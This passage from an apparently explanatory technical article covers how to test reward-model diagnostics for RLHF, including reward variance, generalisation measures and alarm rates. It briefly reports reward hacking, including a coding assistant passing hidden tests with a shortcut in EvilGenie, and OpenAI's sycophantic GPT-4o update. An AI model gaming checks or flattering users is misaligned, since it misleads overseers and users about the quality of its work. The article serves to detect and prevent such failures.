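The proof builds on an earlier result that the policy gradient shrinks as reward variance falls. It also shows that the higher derivatives are small, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly and training is slow. In the two-response example, V differs by a factor of 10,000, so the lower bound on time differs by a factor of about 22. The actual time differed by a factor of 100, so the bound is correct but loose.

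Two further theorems apply to a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The inaccurate model scores one very good response much higher than everything else and puts the rest in the wrong order, which hardly matters because the policy quickly learns to produce the good response. The second shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to produce but nearly equal scores to those of another.

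#### The experiments

To test this, the team trained five reward models with different proportions of on-policy pairs, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale and used each to fine-tune a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The table shows four of the six, with the true reward for comparison.

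| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the original dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxy reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on the original dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

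The negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which the team built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. They come from only six models, so they should not be taken as a general estimate, and Razin and colleagues note that the relation depends on which reward models are included. The correlations were also measured early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy than under the true reward, and it could fall. Accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

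High variance does not guarantee a good policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so this gain came without a corresponding rise in true reward. The reward model that gave the best true reward differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate.

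#### When the algorithm normalises rewards

Multiplying every score by 100 turns the first model's 0.50 and 0.51 into 50 and 51, with a variance of 0.25. Raw variance is therefore meaningless for comparing reward models, so the team first put them on a common scale. After that, low variance means that a reward model's scores cover little of its range on the responses the policy is likely to generate.

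Razin and colleagues report that scaling up rewards to increase their variance did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. They suggest that when variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a sample of responses, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

Some algorithms normalise separately for each prompt. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group contains one of each response in the example, both reward models now give advantages of −1 and +1, which makes the policy updates identical. The theorem assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover this case. Razin and colleagues say that the implications of their theory also apply to GRPO, but they used GRPO only in the experiment with public reward models on different policies. That experiment did not vary reward variance while holding accuracy fixed.

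Normalising by group has its own risk, because it gives tiny differences in score the same influence as large ones. Suppose irrelevant details of wording add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. The model that separates the two responses by 1 still ranks them correctly almost every time, but the model that separates them by 0.01 does so only 56% of the time, and the policy still receives a full-strength update from it. Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses would reveal this difference. With group normalisation, on-policy accuracy should therefore matter more and reward variance less, though these experiments do not test this directly.

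## How to test a diagnostic before relying on it

Most of the evidence for the diagnostics described so far comes from very small samples. The main test of reward variance used six reward models, the test of connectivity used four datasets, and the evidence linking policy sharpness to on-policy loss comes largely from one training run. A developer who wants to use a diagnostic to approve or cancel an expensive fine-tuning run needs a larger test that a useless diagnostic would fail.

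### Designing the test

The developer should first name the outcome that the diagnostic has to predict, because the same reward models can rank differently on different outcomes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter reward models that write out a judgement instead of returning only a score, one with extra training as a judge and one off the shelf. The policy trained with the first peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. The specially trained judge therefore ranks higher if the developer keeps the best checkpoint, but lower if training simply stops at step 460. The developer might define failure as a win rate below 50% against the starting policy, in human comparisons, at a fixed KL divergence.

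Testing a diagnostic also requires a pool of reward models that differ in one factor at a time. Three datasets, three sizes, three random seeds and two levels of label noise would give 54 models. Without this structure, a diagnostic can look good because it tracks something else that affects the outcome, such as model size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used in the same RLHF recipe. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, so any quantity that grows with size would have tracked those results too.

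The invented pool below shows how misleading this can be. Each cell gives the diagnostic's value, followed by the gain in true reward after fine-tuning.

| Reward model size | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1, gain 4 | 2, gain 1 | 3, gain 4 |
| 8 billion | 4, gain 14 | 5, gain 11 | 6, gain 14 |
| 70 billion | 7, gain 24 | 8, gain 21 | 9, gain 24 |

Across all nine models the correlation is 0.93, but among the three models of any one size it is zero. This diagnostic would therefore not help a developer choose between three 8-billion-parameter models.

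In practice, the reward models used to test a diagnostic often differ in several ways at once. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models with different base models, training data and hyperparameters to fine-tune the same starting policy. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on an older multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. The variety makes the comparison more realistic, but the comparison doesn't show whether the better benchmark could distinguish two models that differ only in their training data.

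The starting policy also needs care, because a policy with earlier reinforcement learning might already have habits that imitate or mask the hacking under study. The reward-hacking study *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses language models released before reinforcement learning became a standard part of their training.

Before any fine-tuning, the developer should write down exactly how to compute the diagnostic and which value will count as an alarm. One idea can become dozens of diagnostics, depending on the choice of layer, training step and normalisation. With nine reward models, a useless diagnostic has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.67. If someone tries 20 independent useless ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a correlation that strong.

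The developer then puts the reward models' scores on a common scale and fine-tunes a policy against each model in the pool, with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of optimisation. This is the expensive part, and Frick and colleagues stopped at nine reward models because of the cost. Even with over 12,000 votes, the 95% intervals for their policies' ratings overlap in 17 of the 36 possible pairs, and a pair whose true order is uncertain is poor evidence for or against a diagnostic. Size is not a safe predictor either, since their largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, although three other policies were level with it within the margin of error.

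A diagnostic also has to add something to held-out loss, which is available almost for free. Suppose that, with signs set so that higher is better, a diagnostic has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, held-out loss has one of 0.8, and the two have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for held-out loss is

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.85) / √[ (1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.85²) ] = 0.06

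so the diagnostic contributes almost nothing. *R-Align* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, with accuracy as the baseline. On one dataset, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of RLHF, while a stricter score that also takes account of the judge's reasoning reached 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The pool also included the paper's own reward models, so part of the higher correlation may reflect how those differ from the rest.

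The last step is to apply the diagnostic, with its threshold unchanged, to reward models from a family not used in the earlier steps. Raw gradient norms would probably fail this test because their scale differs between language models.

### Choosing a ground truth

Human comparisons are closest to what a reward model should measure, but they are noisy and slow to collect. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, about 2,000 comparisons per policy narrowed each rating to within about 10 Elo points, and a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. People are also biased, so if voters like long or flattering answers, a diagnostic that detects padding or flattery will appear to raise false alarms.

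A gold reward model gives unlimited labels, and Gao and colleagues' simulation shows how much researchers can learn with one. But a gold model is also a trained network, and heavy optimisation may produce responses as unfamiliar to it as to the proxy. If the two come from the same base model, they may overrate the same responses, and researchers will then count a failure as a success. Gold labels are also perfectly consistent, so they can't be used to test how well a diagnostic that detects disputed labels handles the disagreement in real data. It helps to use a gold model from a different family and to have people judge a sample of the responses that both models score highly, since shared errors would do the most damage there.

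Tasks with checkable answers avoid both problems, though a check can pass a bad answer. *EvilGenie* (2025) tests whether coding assistants cheat on programming problems, and keeps some test cases hidden. In three cases, the tests were so badly distributed that Claude Code running Sonnet 4 passed both the visible and hidden ones with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. The researchers found no other hack that passed every hidden test on an unambiguous problem, so such errors seem rare. A bigger limitation is that developers mostly use reward models where no such check exists.

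### Two large studies of image classifiers

The most thorough tests of diagnostics come from image classification. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) examined more than 40 measurements that might predict a network's generalisation gap, the difference between its test and training error. They varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations of three values per setting. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise have predicted much of the gap.

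*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* scores each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. To reduce confounding, the paper also computes τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting. It averages τ for each of the seven settings, then averages the seven results to get a number called Ψ.

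| Measure | τ over all pairs | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical measure that tracks only depth | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Gradient variance after one pass | 0.070 | 0.098 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

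The depth-only measure does fairly well over all pairs but very poorly on Ψ. In the theorem behind the spectral bound, a larger value allows a larger gap, but in practice larger values went with smaller gaps. Gradient variance, the denominator of GSNR, was informative at the end of training but barely so after one pass. As a yardstick, the last row uses the true gaps with added noise of two percentage points. Even this measure gets a Ψ of only 0.487, because networks that differ in one setting often perform almost equally well.

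Ψ is still an average, so it can hide failures. An older version of sharpness, which does not allow for the size of each weight, had a Ψ of 0.398. Its τ was 0.816 for depth but −0.359 for dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network in training). Anyone who used it to choose between two levels of dropout would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. In the invented pool of reward models, Ψ is 0.5, the average of a τ of 1 when only size varies and a τ of 0 when only the dataset varies.

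For *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) judged each measure by the change of setting where it did worst. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings. For two combinations that differed in one respect, such as depth, they compared all 100 pairs of networks and recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network generalised better. Across about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one change of setting for which it was wrong every time.

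That criterion is severe, since one odd case among thousands is enough to fail a measure, but it is useful for showing where each measure works. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five, and nearly all its failures with depth came from one of the two datasets. A measure that is right 95% of the time in nine settings and never right in a tenth averages 85.5%, but it would mislead a developer working in the tenth.

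Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference between networks was too small to distinguish from chance. Of 4,000 comparisons in which only width changed, 328 remained. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better on average than a coin flip. Most of the networks in Jiang's study used dropout and none in Dziugaite's did, so the result depended on which networks were tested.

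Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use a different kind of test. They make small changes to training that barely affect a network's accuracy, and check whether the measure also stays stable. Path norm, which combines the weights along each route through a network, did badly. In one experiment it started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. Switching to the Adam optimiser lowered it to about 0.1 and changed the shape of the curve, and then cutting the learning rate tenfold raised it back above 100,000, yet the test error hardly changed. Developers could test a reward model diagnostic the same way by training several reward models with different optimisers or learning rates, keeping those that rank on-policy responses equally well, and checking that the diagnostic gives them similar values.

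None of these experiments involved a policy that searches for the network's errors, so they probably understate the difficulty for reward models. They also excluded measures that use validation data, whereas a reward model developer already has held-out loss to compare a diagnostic with.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A developer cannot tell from a correlation how often a diagnostic's alarms will be right. Suppose someone fine-tunes against 50 reward models and 10 fail. If the diagnostic had flagged 8 of those 10 but also 8 of the 40 good ones, half of its alarms were right.

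| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 8 |
| No alarm | 2 | 32 |

The alarm catches 80% of the failures, and half of its warnings are false. It classifies 40 of the 50 models correctly, but an alarm that never went off would do the same, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge it. The alarm is still informative, because flagged models fail half the time and unflagged ones about 6% of the time, compared with 20% of all 50 models.

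The catch rate is also very uncertain because it is estimated from only ten failures. Its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the alarm might miss half of all failures or hardly any. Narrowing the interval to roughly ten points either way would take about 60 failures, or 300 fine-tuning runs at this failure rate.

The share of warnings that are false depends on how common failure is. Suppose a team whose reward models fail only 5% of the time used the same alarm. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch 40 of the 50 failures but also flag 190 of the 950 good models, so only 17% of its warnings would be right. Abahana's early-warning classifier shows the same effect in real data, where only 6.6% of the test cases were reward hacking. The published rates imply that it gave about 180 warnings, of which 30 were correct, and missed 8 cases.

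Whether such an alarm is worth using depends on the cost of checking a model and the cost of a failed run. Suppose each flagged model gets a careful check with fresh human labels, which costs one unit and always gives the right answer, and a failed run costs L units. In the example with 50 models, checking the 16 flagged ones saves 8L − 16 units, while checking all 50 saves 10L − 50. Checking only the flagged models is therefore the best policy when L is between 2 and 17. If L is above 17, the developer should check every model and ignore the alarm.

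### When developers act on the diagnostic

A diagnostic that predicts failure well may stop doing so once developers use it to select or train models. In the mildest case, selection just narrows the range of diagnostic scores. If a diagnostic and the true outcome are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation among the models in the top tenth by that diagnostic is only about 0.48, because most of the remaining variation in the outcome is variation the diagnostic can't explain.

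Training a model to improve the diagnostic is riskier, because it may change the diagnostic's value without changing whatever made that value informative. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the widest possible gap between two classes. The length of its weight vector appears in a valid bound on its error, and a short vector is associated with good generalisation. But halving the vector after training doesn't change any predictions. The length results from running the training algorithm on the data, so changing it directly doesn't improve generalisation. A reward model developer could similarly shrink the gradient norm at the final layer by rescaling the representations.

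Adding the diagnostic to the training loss is therefore a separate experiment, and Jiang and colleagues explain why its results are hard to interpret. If performance does not improve, the extra term may have made training harder, or ordinary training may already have been keeping the measure low. An improvement is also ambiguous, because the term may have helped for some other reason.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests a diagnostic by using it to decide when to stop fine-tuning, rather than by measuring a correlation. Training stopped when too many of the policy's responses had become outliers. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and GPT-4 as the judge, this gave clearly better win rates than letting training continue, and better win rates than a KL penalty. A run that stopped at the same step without consulting the outliers would show whether the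 statistic mattered or whether stopping early was enough.

Abahana tested the reward model's uncertainty as a penalty. The share of transitions with reward hacking fell from 14.5% to 11.3% with a light penalty and to 10.9% with a heavier one. The 95% interval for the heavier penalty's effect runs from a fall of 9.4 points to a rise of 2.3, so even 256 transitions per setting were too few to establish that the penalty helped.

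### What developers report checking

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe simpler checks. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports reward model accuracy of 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on another benchmark, RMB. A second pass over the same preference data made performance collapse, so Cohere used each example once, starting with about 4 million lower-quality samples and ending with about 350,000 better ones. In the final stage of training the policy, Cohere alternated between two kinds of optimisation until human preference for its outputs stopped improving.

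*Nemotron-Cascade* describes RewardBench scores as useful but not always predictive of the policy's quality, and puts more weight on how each reward model behaves in training. One sign of this behaviour is response length, which is easy to log and needs no labels. It stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion-parameter one, where the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

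In *Rufus-Air*, a wide gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in existing data was a poor guide to how the reward model behaved on-policy. Before training, empty or degenerate responses were removed and the reward model scored the rest of the preference data. HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap of the datasets, but *Rufus-Air* reports that the reward model struggled to evaluate HelpSteer3 prompts consistently once the policy was writing the responses.

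OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after a longer list of checks. The newsletter Interconnects lists offline evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations and trials with a small set of users, and estimates that they produced hundreds of signals. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says that the changes to training weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The hundreds of signals did not help because none of them measured sycophancy, and the one warning, from the expert testers, had no threshold attached.

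### A staged procedure

A developer can put these pieces in order of expense, so that the cheaper checks decide where to spend human labels.

| Stage | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training the reward model | Defines failure, sets thresholds, and holds out whole groups of users and source models | Less training data |
| After training it | Measures held-out loss, accuracy on reworded pairs, and any gradient diagnostics | A little compute |
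| Before fine-tuning | Samples many responses per prompt from the starting policy and asks people to compare some, including the highest-scoring | A few hundred comparisons |
| Trial run | Fine-tunes a small policy further than the real one will go, and has people judge the result | A short training run and a few hundred more comparisons |
| Full run | Logs length, uncertainty and reward on separate prompts, and collects human judgements at planned checkpoints | Fresh labels at each checkpoint |

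A few hundred labels are enough to estimate accuracy roughly and to find fairly common faults. With 400 comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Someone who reads 300 responses has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of them, but would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in 10,000. Including the highest-scoring responses and pushing the trial run too far both help, because they make rare, overrated responses more common.

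An untested diagnostic can still be useful in this procedure if it is used only to guide attention, for example to choose which responses people read. Until it has passed a test like the one described above, its result should not be grounds for cancelling a run or skipping the human comparisons for a reward model.

Developers should also run the small trial on a random sample of flagged reward models. If they discard every flagged model, they can't find out which alarms were false or improve their estimate of how often the diagnostic is right.
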